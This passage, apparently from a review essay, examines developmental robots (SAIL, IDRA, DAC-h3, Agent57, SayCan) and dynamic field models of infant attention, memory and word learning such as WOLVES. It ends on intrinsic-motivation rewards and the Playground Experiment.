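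This amounts to a small ablation of the link between memory and selective attention, and the link did change behaviour. But each condition was run only once, with just 25 grasps per run in the ball test. The experiment also does not show that the robot learns more as a result, only that memory can redirect attention, which the formula guarantees once the link works. Hülse and colleagues admit that "no developmental learning is directly involved", because the robot's eye and arm movements had been learned in earlier experiments and were now fixed. In those experiments, the robot could learn to reach for what it saw only after it had learned to move its eyes accurately. Infants learn the two skills in the same order, and here the order follows from what each skill needs as input, without any timetable. The strong reading of Oudeyer's argument requires this kind of explanation, although the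 engineers ran the two stages themselves.

### IDRA and the black star

SAIL's teachers and the Aberystwyth engineers chose their robots' goals. Franchi, Mutti and Gini (2016), in *From learning to new goal generation in a bioinspired robotic setup*, tried to get a robot to develop new goals itself. Their architecture, IDRA, ran on NAO, a small commercial humanoid, and had modules loosely modelled on three regions of the brain.

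An instincts module produces a signal that rises when the robot meets a built-in criterion, which in the experiments was seeing strong colours. A second module sorts what the robot sees into at most 128 categories, and stores a new category only if the instinct signal or a learned interest is high enough. The designers call it working memory, though it is really a lasting store. A third module, the goal generator, gives each category a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates it by

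$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y_i - w_i\,y_i^2)$$

where $y_i$ is how well the current view fits category $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a perfect fit and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and after 20 exposures it is about 0.88. A view that fits a heavily weighted category then interests the robot even if the instinct is silent. Selective attention closes the loop, because the robot moves its head less when it is interested, so it sees more of what interests it.

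The researchers first showed the robot a board of black shapes, including a star, and it looked evenly at all of them. They then showed it three brightly coloured stars. When the black shapes returned, the robot looked mostly at the star, while its instinct signal stayed low. In another experiment, the robot held a red toy and moved its arm at random. A table recorded how rewarding each movement had been, and over about a thousand cycles the arm settled into three regions that brought the toy into view.

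IDRA acquired its new goal in a way closer to conditioning than to a child's choice of project. The robot developed a preference for stars because they had appeared together with colour, much as a dog learns to respond to a bell that has been paired with food. The first board gives a baseline for the star experiment, but Franchi and colleagues did not switch off the goal generator or the link from head movement to interest, so the experiment does not show which parts the result needed. They list the robot's inability to forget as a limitation. It can hold at most 128 categories, so it would soon run out of room if it kept encountering new things.

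Other groups have used different mechanisms to give learners their own goals. Oudeyer's robots chose activities based on learning progress, and in 2025 a simulated robot learned the meaning of simple commands partly through curiosity.

### DAC-h3, a robot that asks for names

*DAC-h3* (Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) combined object and face recognition, speech, planning, a model of the robot's own body and a long-term memory of its experiences on the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot 104 cm tall. The system has four layers, from the body and its needs up to plans and memories. The lower layers collect facts about the scene for the upper ones, which supply names and plans for the lower ones to use.

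The robot has two drives, one to seek missing information about the objects in front of it and one to talk about what it knows. Each drive starts at 0.5 and falls every second by $n\delta$, where $n$ is the number of unknown objects for the first drive and of known objects for the second. The constant $\delta$ sets how pushy the robot is. When a drive reaches 0.25, the robot acts. With three unknown toys and $\delta = 0.01$, the first drive takes about eight seconds to reach that level, and the robot then points to a toy, looks at it and asks what it is. Once the robot has learned the names, the first drive falls more slowly and the second prompts it to talk about the toys instead.

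Somebody who hears a new word has to guess which of the many things in view the speaker means. The robot avoids this old problem in language learning by pointing to an object first. The person then has to work out which object the robot means, which is easy for a person. The long-term memory also records the robot's drives and goals, so it can answer when somebody asks why it did something. In one of its short narratives, the robot says "I have the toy because you gave it to me".

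To test the system, Moulin-Frier and colleagues asked six newcomers to get the robot to rearrange an octopus, a cube and a duck on a table, with two people at each of three values of $\delta$. At the fastest setting, the robot learned the names sooner but hardly let people speak. At the slowest, one person finished very quickly and the other took a long time. With two people per setting and no statistical analysis, the effect of the drive is hard to separate from differences between people. The experiment also left out the storytelling and the naming of body parts and actions, so it could not show what the long-term memory contributed.

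Much of what looks like development in this robot came from its designers. They wrote its plans for giving and taking objects in advance, along with its way of phrasing questions, and they bought its speech recognition system. They also acknowledge giving it the concept of an "entity", a thing with slots for a name, a position and other properties. The robot's curiosity therefore consists of filling in these predefined slots.

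### Soar, ACT-R and CLARION

General cognitive architectures come from an older tradition that aimed to model human thought rather than to raise a robot. Soar, which dates from 1982, began with knowledge in the form of symbols and rules, as did ACT-R and CLARION, and its developers later added other forms of learning. Weng and Hwang object that in Soar and ACT-R a programmer has to decide what each element stands for, whereas a mother can teach her child without knowing how the child's brain represents anything. CLARION has drives, but its designers attach goals to them beforehand. Soar can set itself subgoals, but only in pursuit of goals it already has. *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* (Romero, Bellas and Duro, 2023) compared 17 architectures, including these three and SASE, on motivation, learning, attention and contextual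 memory, which retrieves knowledge according to the situation it applies to. None had all four in the form that a robot would need to keep learning throughout its life in places its designers had not foreseen. ACT-R, for example, had learning, contextual memory and attention, but no way to set its own goals. The few architectures that could discover their own goals had no contextual memory. The review compared features, not performance, so it does not show what any of the missing parts would have added.

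### A proposal to train the modules together

*A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021), by Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues, proposes another way to join modules. A probabilistic generative model is a learned description of how hidden causes produce what a learner senses, such as how the category "duck" produces certain shapes and sounds. In the proposal, every module is such a model, and brain anatomy suggests which modules a developing robot needs and how to connect them. Two modules communicate by sharing a hidden variable and exchanging probabilities about it.

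Suppose a vision module and a word module share the variable $z$, the category of the toy on the table. If the image $o_1$ and the spoken word $o_2$ depend on each other only through $z$, then

$$p(z \mid o_1, o_2) \;\propto\; \frac{p(z \mid o_1)\; p(z \mid o_2)}{p(z)}$$

If DAC-h3's three toys are equally likely in advance, a vision module with a poor view might give the cube 50%, the duck 40% and the octopus 10%. From a mumbled word, the word module might give them 20%, 70% and 10%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each toy gives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives about 26%, 72% and 3%. Both modules can now learn from these combined probabilities, so a word can change how the vision module recognizes a duck, and a picture can change how the word module interprets a word. An engineer still chooses which variables the modules share, but the modules learn what those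 variables contain, so the engineer fixes less in advance than with DAC-h3's slots.

Taniguchi and colleagues reviewed existing modules and discussed how to connect them, but they did not train a whole-brain model. The design would suit ablations well, since cutting one shared variable removes exactly one link between modules.

### Agent57

DeepMind provided the best-tested combination in 2020, in a program that plays video games. Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues described it in *Agent57*, named after the 57 Atari games that researchers use as a standard test. A simple learner can do well on most of these games, but in some the player has to explore for a long time before scoring at all. Agent57 joins four mechanisms:

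1. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, serves as a kind of working memory.
2. An episodic store keeps a compressed record of the situations in the current game. A situation unlike anything in the store earns a novelty reward, which is larger if the program has rarely met such situations in earlier games either.
3. The network learns a family of 32 policies, from pure score-seekers to keen explorers. Policy $j$ learns from the reward $r_t = r^{\text{score}}_t + \beta_j\, r^{\text{novelty}}_t$, where $\beta_j$ is between 0 and 0.3, and each policy has its own discount factor.
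4. Before each game, a controller chooses which policy to play. It favours those that have recently scored well but sometimes tries the others.

The discount factors matter as much as novelty in some games. With a factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about 70 steps, and with 0.9999, after about 6,900. In *Skiing*, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, so a policy with a low discount factor learns nothing useful from it. The controller can shift towards policies with high discount factors in that game and towards those with lower ones elsewhere. This is meta-control in Dupoux and colleagues' terms, although the controller chooses among only 32 settings and its only signal is the score.

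Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program with a higher average score, had beaten it in 51. The team also compared Agent57 with relatives that lacked some of its parts:

| Program | Novelty reward | Controller | Games above the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | no | no | 52 |
| R2D2 with a controller | no | yes | 54 |
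| Never Give Up | yes | no | 51 |
| Agent57 | yes | yes | 57 |

If the contributions simply added up, the novelty reward (one game fewer) and the controller (two more) would give 53 games. The actual figure of 57 suggests that the two make each other more useful. Without the controller, the novelty reward may lower scores in games that need no exploring, and a controller has little to choose from if no policy is rewarded for novelty. But Agent57 also used separate networks for the two kinds of reward and trained on stretches of play twice as long, so some of the four extra games may be due to those changes. The team found that the separate networks made training more stable and that the longer stretches helped in games such as *Solaris*, where rewards come late.

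Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play, to beat the human benchmark on every game. The human tester who set the benchmark had practised each game for about two hours. Agent57 also started each game with a fresh network, so it never built on skills from other games. In 2022 a DeepMind team that included some of the same researchers cut the experience needed to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. They kept the curiosity-driven policies and the controller, and the savings came mostly from faster and more stable training. Later successes have relied less on combining several systems. In 2025 *Nature* published DreamerV3, which learns a world model and practises inside it. It handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Its only incentive to explore was a small bonus for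 acting unpredictably.

The systems differ mainly in where their motives came from and in whether anybody tested the combination:

| System | Selective attention | Memory | Source of motivation | Social contact | Test with a part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | learned turns towards familiar objects | tree of past situations, plus the latest context | trainers' "good" and "bad" buttons | teaching by touch | none |
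| Aberystwyth | choice of the next place to look | places seen in the last 20 seconds and their features | preferences set by engineers | none | single runs with and without the links |
| IDRA | smaller head movements when interested | up to 128 categories | attraction to colour, then learned interests | none | none |
| DAC-h3 | gaze and pointing | record of entities, long-term history | drives to learn and to tell | conversation | none; only the speed of the drives varied |
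| Whole-brain model | proposed | proposed | proposed | proposed | nothing whole to test |
| Agent57 | no separate mechanism | recurrent network, store of the current game | score and novelty | none | several, partly mixed with other changes |

### The toddler barrier

None of the robots came close to a small child's range of abilities. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, think this is a general pattern and call it the Toddler Barrier. They place it at about two years of age in one part of the paper and about three in another, both before fluent speech. They argue that the barrier matters because speech gives access to what other people know. A child can ask, imitate and listen to explanations, while a machine that stops short of the barrier has to find out nearly everything by itself. They draw a later barrier at about six, when children begin to read to learn.

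Stefik and Price note that researchers had already demonstrated curiosity, imitation and early language in separate models. So the barrier is getting these abilities to develop from one another in a single learner. DAC-h3, for example, can hold a conversation that a two-year-old might manage, but its speech did not develop from anything it had learned before.

Stefik and Price's explanation is that developmental robots never had the experiences through which children acquire these abilities. They describe a children's museum in Tacoma where water runs between trays full of toy boats and ducks, and where children find out how things float, copy each other, and tease. They suggest similar playrooms for robots, with people and other robots as playmates. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by raising one robot in such a room and an identical one in a laboratory.

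Since 2023, pretrained models have changed what the barrier means. A robot connected to a large language model can talk fluently without having developed speech, and it can draw on what people have written. But Stefik and Price also had in mind a learner that uses words to learn more about the things in front of it. On that point, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cautions that a robot that picks the right skill has not necessarily learned a new use for an object or changed its beliefs after a failure.

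### Why the robots stopped

These robots lacked experience more than computing power. SAIL ran on a PC with 512 megabytes of memory, but Weng and Hwang did not expect to need much more speed. Finding an entry in their tree takes time proportional to the logarithm of its size, so growing from $10^7$ bytes to $10^{14}$, their estimate for a human brain, would only double the work ($14/7 = 2$). They called this a rough exercise. Computers have become far more than twice as fast since then, yet no robot of this kind has developed adult abilities. SAIL learned navigation from ten laps of a building. At its rate of ten images a second, it would have needed about 250 years to see as many frames as Agent57. Language models avoided this limit because people had already written the text they learn from.

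Hand-made interfaces are a better explanation for DAC-h3 and the general architectures. If everything that passes between modules has to fit a predefined format, the robot can't learn anything that the format can't represent. Romero and colleagues found that in all the architectures they reviewed, designers chose what the robot represents about its surroundings. Hülse and colleagues point out that when engineers calibrate modules separately and then join them, the modules' small errors add up to a large one. The same researchers report from earlier work that learning the skills in stages can compensate for this. However, SAIL had one learning program and almost no hand-made interfaces, and it stopped early too, so better interfaces may be necessary but can't be enough.

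Current robot models have largely replaced such interfaces with joint training. *Physical AI* describes vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output movements. One of them, π0.5, was trained on robot actions, web data and descriptions of subtasks together. Other systems keep a narrow interface and pass numbers through it, as Taniguchi proposed. In SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, a language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for a request, and a second model, trained on the robot's own experience, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current situation. The robot chooses the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. If "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success because no sponge is in reach, its product is 0.06, so the robot chooses "look for a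 sponge", which scores 0.3 and 0.9 for a product of 0.27. In the developers' ablation, the full system planned correctly in 84% of test tasks, and a version without the second model did so in 67%. This is good evidence that combining knowledge from text with knowledge of a particular body helps, but it is little evidence about curiosity or memory, which SayCan doesn't have.

A third explanation is that developmental robotics had no shared benchmark. Its researchers reported laps, glances, arm positions and conversations, which can't be compared with one another. Agent57's developers had human scores for 57 games, so they could see what each part contributed. But the lack of a benchmark mostly explains why nobody knows whether the combinations worked, and does less to explain why the robots didn't progress further. A narrow benchmark could also have misled researchers, since Agent57 mastered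 all 57 games but couldn't carry a skill from one to the next. *Physical AI* suggests measuring a developmental robot's range of skills, how well it retains and recombines them, whether it adapts to changes in its body, how serious its mistakes are, and how much effort its tutors must make.

Finally, the field's founders may have been wrong to expect that a modest set of built-in mechanisms, a body and patient teachers would start a process that kept building on itself. This hasn't happened in more than 25 years, whereas pretraining on text has produced conversation and much else without any of these. That is serious evidence against the founders' expectation, at least for learners with as little experience as their robots had. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that such mechanisms would help a learner that is already capable. Agent57 and SayCan give that claim some support,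 and psychologists could test it for children with models such as WOLVES, which couples attention with memory to explain how children learn words.

The obvious experiment is to add an episodic memory, a curiosity reward and a human tutor to a current robot model, separately and together, and run each version for months. *Physical AI* (October 2026) found that researchers had typically demonstrated such mechanisms "separately and over short periods". Its examples of current work emphasize other approaches, such as models that predict what the robot will see next and early trials of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, for planning tasks and working out why an attempt failed.

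## Does coupling attention with memory explain what children do?

Giving a robot attention and memory shows whether the robot works, but not whether children learn the same way. To find that out, psychologists need a model whose numerical predictions they can test against children's behaviour. Some of the most detailed models of this kind belong to dynamic field theory, which grew out of Thelen and Smith's dynamic systems theory. Critics found the older theory vague, and dynamic field theory avoids this by making modellers give a number for the strength of every link between attention and memory.

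### The equation of a dynamic neural field

A dynamic neural field is a simulated population of neurons arranged along a scale, such as positions from left to right or the colours of a colour wheel. Neurons that respond to similar values are neighbours. Shun-ichi Amari published the basic equation in 1977, and Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, a tutorial, gives it in essentially this form:

$$\tau\,\dot u(x,t) = -u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + \int w(x-x')\,g\big(u(x',t)\big)\,dx'$$

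Here $u(x,t)$ is the activation at position $x$ at time $t$, $\dot u$ is the rate at which it changes, and a larger $\tau$ makes the field change more slowly. The term $-u$ makes activation decay, and without input it returns to the resting level $h$, which is negative. $S$ is the input, such as the sight of a toy on the left.

The integral adds up the effects of the other neurons. The function $g$ is close to 0 for a neuron whose activation is well below zero and close to 1 for one well above it, so only active neurons influence the rest. How they do so depends on the distance $d$ between them:

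$$w(d) = a\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_a^2} - b\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_b^2}$$

The first part is excitation and the second is inhibition, which reaches further because $\sigma_b$ is larger than $\sigma_a$. With $a=15$, $\sigma_a=4$, $b=10$ and $\sigma_b=8$, an active neuron adds 5 to neurons at its own position and subtracts about 4 from those eight positions away. A strong enough input therefore produces a narrow peak of activation that sustains activity in nearby neurons and suppresses it in those further away.

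If the excitation is very strong, the peak survives after the input has gone, and the field acts as a working memory. If the modeller also subtracts a constant at every distance, so that every active neuron inhibits all the others, only one peak can survive at a time, and the field acts as selective attention. The same equation covers both processes, with different settings.

A slower equation covers longer-term memory. Wherever the field has a peak, a memory trace $m$ grows, and elsewhere it fades:

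$$\dot m = \frac{g(u)-m}{\tau_{\text{build}}}\ \text{ where } u>0, \qquad \dot m = -\frac{m}{\tau_{\text{decay}}}\ \text{ where } u\le 0$$

The trace feeds back into the field as extra input, so a place that has already had a peak reaches threshold more easily. In the model of word learning described below, activation changes over about 40 milliseconds, traces build over roughly 10 seconds, and they fade over 8 seconds to 2 minutes, depending on the learner's age.

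### Reaching for the wrong place

Babies between about 7 and 12 months make a mistake called the A-not-B error, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, the baby finds it, and they repeat this a few times. The experimenter then hides the toy at B, a little to one side, while the baby watches. After a short delay, the baby reaches for A again. Piaget thought that babies of this age didn't yet understand that an object has its own location, regardless of what they have done to find it.

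In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Thelen, Smith, Gregor Schöner and Christian Scheier proposed that the error comes from the coupling of ordinary processes (looking, planning, reaching and remembering), without appealing to any concept of objects. Their model has a field for planning the direction of a reach. Seeing the toy go to B adds activation at B, which fades once the toy is out of view. Each earlier reach to A leaves a trace at A that fades much more slowly.

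Suppose that the trace at A is worth 2, and that the cue at B starts at 5 and halves every second. Ignoring the interaction between neurons, the baby reaches for whichever place has more activation:

| Delay | Activation at A | Activation at B | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 | B |
| 1 second | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 1.25 | A |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 0.6 | A |

The switch comes after about 1.3 seconds. A baby who had reached to A less often, and so had a trace of 1, would still reach correctly after two seconds. Each wrong reach also strengthens the trace at A, making the next error more likely. In an older baby, the neurons at B excite one another strongly enough to maintain the peak after the cue has gone, and she reaches correctly after every delay in the table. In this account, she has improved because the interaction in her planning field has become stronger, and she need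 not have acquired a new idea about objects.

Two earlier findings by Smith, Thelen and two colleagues fit this explanation better than Piaget's. Babies made the error even when there was no toy and the experimenter only waved a lid and put it back. They mostly stopped making it if they sat for the reaches to A and stood for the reach to B. Standing up shouldn't change what a baby believes about hidden objects, but it could easily weaken the influence of reaches she planned while sitting.

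Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, doubted that the field model was as embodied as its makers wanted. The criticism is fair, because the model's field for planning reaches is a row of numbers and the model doesn't include an arm. Munakata had also published a neural network that produced the A-not-B error from competition between a lasting trace of the earlier searches and a short-lived memory of the latest hiding place. Both models need two kinds of memory that fade at different speeds and compete to control the reach. The error is good evidence for that competition, but not for the field model in particular.

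### How a glance becomes a word

*Word-Object Learning via Visual Exploration in Space (WOLVES)* (Bhat, Spencer and Samuelson, 2022) takes the same kind of field used to explain the A-not-B error and uses it to explain how babies successfully work out what words mean from ambiguous scenes.

Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed babies of 12 and 14 months a series of 30 slides. Each slide lasted four seconds and showed two unfamiliar objects while a voice spoke two unfamiliar words. No slide showed which word went with which object. But there were only six words, so each one came up on about ten slides, always with its own object and only about twice with each of the others. Afterwards the babies heard one word at a time, and they looked longer at the right object for about four of the six words.

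WOLVES simulates this moment by moment. It combines two earlier models, one of how people look around a scene and one of how children link words to objects. Suppose a slide shows a blue object, named "bosa", and a red one. Contrast fields respond to colours and shapes that are not already in working memory, which at first means those of both objects. They pass activation to the attention fields, which can hold only one peak. Because the objects are equally new, random noise determines which one the model looks at, in this case the red one.

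Attention then passes the object's colour, shape and location to working memory. Once a peak forms in working memory, another field suppresses attention to the object's location, which releases the model's gaze. The contrast fields no longer respond to red, which is now in working memory, and the model looks next at the blue object.

If a word sounds during a look, activation from the word and the object combines in another field, where it forms a peak and leaves a memory trace. Early on, the trace may well be wrong, because the model might be looking at red when "bosa" sounds. But over many slides the word coincides with the blue object more often than with any other, so that trace becomes the strongest. Eventually the word alone can form the peak that links "bosa" with blue. This peak blocks a new link with red, since the field can hold only one peak. It also makes the blue object stand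 out in the contrast fields, so the model tends to look there next, which strengthens the correct trace.

The loop can magnify tiny differences. Bhat and colleagues ran the same model twice, with the same settings and slide order and an eighth of the usual noise. In both runs the model looked at the first two slides in similar ways, but it looked at the last three very differently and learned far better in one run than in the other. Yu and Smith had found that babies who learned well made fewer, longer looks than those who learned badly. If the model is right, some of that difference may have arisen during the experiment rather than from lasting differences between the babies.

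Looking back and forth too often can hurt word learning, because each extra glance during a slide is another chance to link a word to the wrong object. In 1,500 simulations with different strengths of spatial attention, the model learned best when it made between 2.25 and 3 looks per slide. Experimenters could test this by using flashes or other cues to make babies look back and forth more or less often.

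### How well it fits, and what the fit costs

Bhat and colleagues simulated 12 published experiments on children and adults and compared WOLVES with two simpler models. One, by George Kachergis, Chen Yu and Richard Shiffrin (2012), stores many possible links for each word and strengthens them in proportion to the attention they receive. The other, Pursuit, favours one hypothesis about each word at a time.

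| | WOLVES | Kachergis's model | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Data values covered | 132 | 69 | 69 |
| Average error on the shared data | 13.5% | 20.0% | 42.1% |
| Average error on three held-out experiments | 4.1% | 47.4% | 23.9% |
| AIC (lower is better) | −239.7 | −295.8 | −193.3 |
| BIC (lower is better) | −96.7 | −289.1 | −186.6 |

WOLVES accounts for nearly twice as much data because it simulates where children look as well as what they answer. It had the lowest error in 12 of 17 conditions. The other five conditions all came from one study by Kachergis's own group.

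The last two rows favour Kachergis's model because they include a charge for complexity. With $N$ data values, a mean squared error MSE and $k$ free parameters,

$$\text{AIC} = N\ln(\text{MSE}) + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = N\ln(\text{MSE}) + k\ln N$$

On the 69 shared values, the first term of AIC is −367.7 for WOLVES and −301.8 for Kachergis's model, so WOLVES fits better by about 66 points. But the penalty for its 64 parameters is 128 points, compared with 6 for Kachergis's model, so its AIC is worse. BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily, and on that measure WOLVES also scores worse than Pursuit.

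The charge is partly deserved. A model with 64 adjustable numbers and 69 shared data values could probably fit many results that children never produce, and Bhat and colleagues accept that they still have to show that WOLVES is not too flexible. They also adjusted it by hand, because there was no established method for optimising this kind of model automatically. Each run of the simulations took a week, so it wasn't practical to keep adjusting the model to fit the data from Kachergis's group better. The held-out experiments are a better safeguard than either formula, because a model overfitted to one set of data usually does badly on another. The team set the parameters without those three experiments, and WOLVES then had the lowest error on all of them. In one of the three, they still varied the rate of forgetting to represent children of different ages, though they allowed both rivals a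 similar adjustment.

One held-out experiment also bears on an old dispute about whether people keep one guess about a word's meaning or many. Adults heard a word, saw five objects and picked one. If they had been wrong about that word the last time, they did no better than chance (20%), as though they remembered nothing about the objects they hadn't picked. WOLVES was right 19% of the time after a wrong answer and 51% after a right one. Kachergis's model scored 48% and 58%, which is much too good after an error, and Pursuit scored 18% and 83%. WOLVES has no hypotheses in it, but the slides were so short that it usually had time to form only one link per slide. If that is why people did no better than chance after an error, longer slides with more repetitions of the word should let them beat it.

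To cover seven studies of children from 11 months to 8 years old, the modellers changed only how fast memory traces build and fade in WOLVES. Babies of 16 months learn a word best when its object comes back on the very next slides, 20-month-olds learn about equally well in either order, and four-year-olds learn better when other pairs come in between. WOLVES reproduced this pattern with fading constants of about 8, 12 and 24 seconds, which leave 14%, 26% and 51% of a trace after 16 seconds. When Bhat and colleagues varied the forgetting rate in Kachergis's model, it didn't produce the same pattern.

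Independent research supports putting memory at the centre. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, reports evidence that memory may be a better predictor than age or vocabulary of how well children between two and six learn words in this way. The review also describes a result that WOLVES cannot explain. Before the main task, experimenters showed people word–object pairs, some correct and some wrong. Four-year-olds learned best when more of these pairs had been correct, ten-year-olds did equally well either way, and adults learned best when more had been wrong. WOLVES gets better with age, as people do, but it doesn't reproduce this reversal, so something besides the speed of remembering and forgetting must change as children grow up.

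### Predictions made in advance

Predicting a new result supports a model more than matching a published one. The half of WOLVES that links words to objects had already made a successful prediction. In *Grounding Word Learning in Space* (2011), Larissa Samuelson, Smith and colleagues showed that young children connect a name with an object partly by remembering where the object usually is. Their field model predicted that colour wouldn't help in the same way as place, and a further experiment with children confirmed this.

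Bhat, Samuelson and Spencer (2023), in *Formal theories clarify the complex*, applied the full model to two existing studies of babies between 9 and 22 months old. In one, a spoken word slowed babies' visual processing of new objects. In the other, 22-month-olds matched a new word to an object mainly by how new the object was, not by whether they knew the other objects' names. The extension makes the model more general, but those findings were already published, so the simulations were a weak test of it.

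The riskiest prediction of WOLVES is that two similar objects on the same slide help learning, though most people would expect them to be confusing. When two objects have nearly the same colour, their peaks in working memory overlap and support each other, because neighbouring neurons excite each other. The memory of the first object lingers and delays storing the second, so the model looks at each object for longer and forms stronger traces. It becomes quick at storing very different objects and soon looks away.

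Bhat, Spencer and Samuelson (2024), in *Similarity in object properties supports cross-situational word learning*, preregistered the prediction and tested it on 30 adults in two groups. Both groups saw the same 12 cartoon creatures, drawn with finely graded colours and shapes. One group always saw them in pairs that were close in colour or shape, and the other in pairs that differed in both. In the test, people who had seen similar pairs looked at the right creature for an average of 3.88 seconds out of 8, and the others for 3.28. The model had predicted 4.26 and 3.52.

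Rival models that represent objects as separate symbols cannot make this prediction, because no two symbols are more alike than any other two. But the evidence for it is weak. With 15 people in each group, the gap of 0.6 seconds is compatible with a true difference anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.2 seconds. The people who had seen different creatures looked at the wrong one for slightly longer than the right one, so by this measure they had learned nothing. Adults usually learn in such tasks, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with a direct question about which creature is which. The experiment also provides no evidence yet about children, whom the theory is mainly meant to explain. WOLVES also can't explain why similar-sounding words make learning harder, because it treats each word as a separate unit with no sound.

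### Does the coupling have to be there?

These models show that a system in which attention and memory shape each other can produce much of what children do. Showing that the coupling is also necessary would require removing it and finding that nothing else compensates.

Bhat and colleagues came close to this by varying the strength of individual links. The model learned badly when the link from word memory back to attention was weak, and learned well once that link passed a certain strength. The link from the traces to the field of word meanings worked best at a medium strength. If it was too weak, old knowledge had no effect, and if it was too strong, wrong traces took over as well as right ones.

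However, Bhat and colleagues counted a word as learned in these simulations if the model looked at the right object during the test, which requires the link from memory to attention. A model with that link cut might have excellent memory traces and still fail. Modellers can inspect the traces directly, as Bhat and colleagues did in other simulations, or they could cut the link during the slides and restore it for the test. If that model did as well as the full version, it would not have needed memory to guide its looking while it learned.

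The comparison with rival models doesn't settle the question either, because Kachergis's model also couples attention with memory. A word's existing links attract attention, and attention strengthens links, but the model calculates these effects once per slide, while WOLVES does so many times a second. WOLVES's advantage over Kachergis's model on the held-out experiments is therefore evidence for coupling within a single glance, not for coupling in general.

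A different kind of learner may also explain children's word learning. *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs*, a 2020 paper, trained a neural network to match words with images and found that it accounted for a variety of results from the word-learning literature. Other networks have since learned words from video recorded by a camera on a child's head. If such a network can match children's answers without choosing where to look, those answers alone can't establish that coupling attention with memory is needed to explain them. Where children look is harder to match, and a theory meant to explain what children do has to explain that too.

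An experiment on babies could separate the possibilities. One baby would look freely while an eye tracker recorded her gaze. A second would see the same objects light up one at a time, in the order the first baby had looked at them and for the same durations. Both would get nearly the same information, but only the first baby's memory could influence what she saw next. If she learned more words, the loop between attention and memory would itself contribute to learning. If both learned equally well, babies would need only good data, whether or not they had selected it themselves.

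### What takes the place of motivation

The closest thing WOLVES has to a motive is a preference for novelty, which arises because its contrast fields respond to anything not in working memory. The model has no reward, and nothing in it can permanently weaken this preference or replace it with another. The preference can also hinder learning. When one object stays the same from slide to slide and the other keeps changing, babies lose interest in the repeated one and learn fewer words, and WOLVES shows much the same pattern.

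Novelty captures little of what a child brings to the task. A baby can turn away from the screen, point at something to hear its name, or try to please her mother, and she is often tired or hungry. The model takes whatever slides the experimenter shows and never chooses a word to learn. It includes no other people, and its looks are only shifts of attention, since it has no eyes or hands to move. It therefore tests the interaction between attention and memory, two of the systems on Oudeyer's list, but not whether a drive that responds to the learner's own progress would change the result.

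## Is curiosity necessary, or does it only speed learning up?

The WOLVES model attends to whatever is new, and learning a word gives it no reward. A child's motives affect what she learns, because they steer her attention and she can learn only from what she attends to. If one toddler spends the morning pulling at a toy box while her twin watches the rain, they will learn different things in the same room. The gap can widen, because a child who has understood one lever will learn more from the next. An engineer who wants a machine to direct its own attention therefore has to choose what should count as interesting.

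### What to reward

A reward for novelty pays the learner for situations it has rarely met. A common version pays $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the $N$th visit, so the first visit is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Agent57 had a bonus of this general kind. A reward for prediction error pays for surprise. The learner guesses what will happen next, and the worse the guess, the higher the reward. A reward for learning progress pays for getting better at guessing:

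$$\text{LP} = \bar e_{\text{older}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

Here $\bar e_{\text{older}}$ is the learner's average error over an earlier stretch of attempts at an activity, and $\bar e_{\text{recent}}$ is its average error over the latest stretch. Three activities show how much the choice matters:

| Activity | Older error | Recent error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
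|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an untuned television | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Switching a familiar lamp | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Working the lever of a new toy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A learner that seeks prediction error will keep watching a television that shows unpredictable flicker. Its guesses about the flicker can't improve, so the reward never falls, while the reward from pressing a lever shrinks as the learner masters it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give a more dangerous example. A robot that seeks surprises might discover that running fast into a wall makes it bounce in ways it can't predict, and keep doing it. Rewarding novelty instead doesn't reliably solve the problem, since every frame of flicker is new to the learner.

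The learner that follows its progress picks the lever and moves on once its error there stops falling.

Learning progress has its own difficulties. The learner must compare errors within one activity. Otherwise, a switch from the television (0.50) to the lamp (0.02) would look like progress of 0.48, more than three times the lever's, and the learner would learn to keep switching. It also has no error record for an activity it has never tried, so designers usually add some random exploration. Finally, errors can rise. If the lever jams and the error jumps from 0.02 to 0.30, progress is −0.28, and the jammed lever ranks below the television even though there is now something to find out. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the usual formula may be sub-optimal and propose taking the absolute value, which would put the jammed lever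 first.

### The Playground Experiment

The program that Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner wrote has to discover for itself which experiences belong to the same activity. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did, and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds about 250 of them, the program cuts it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike.
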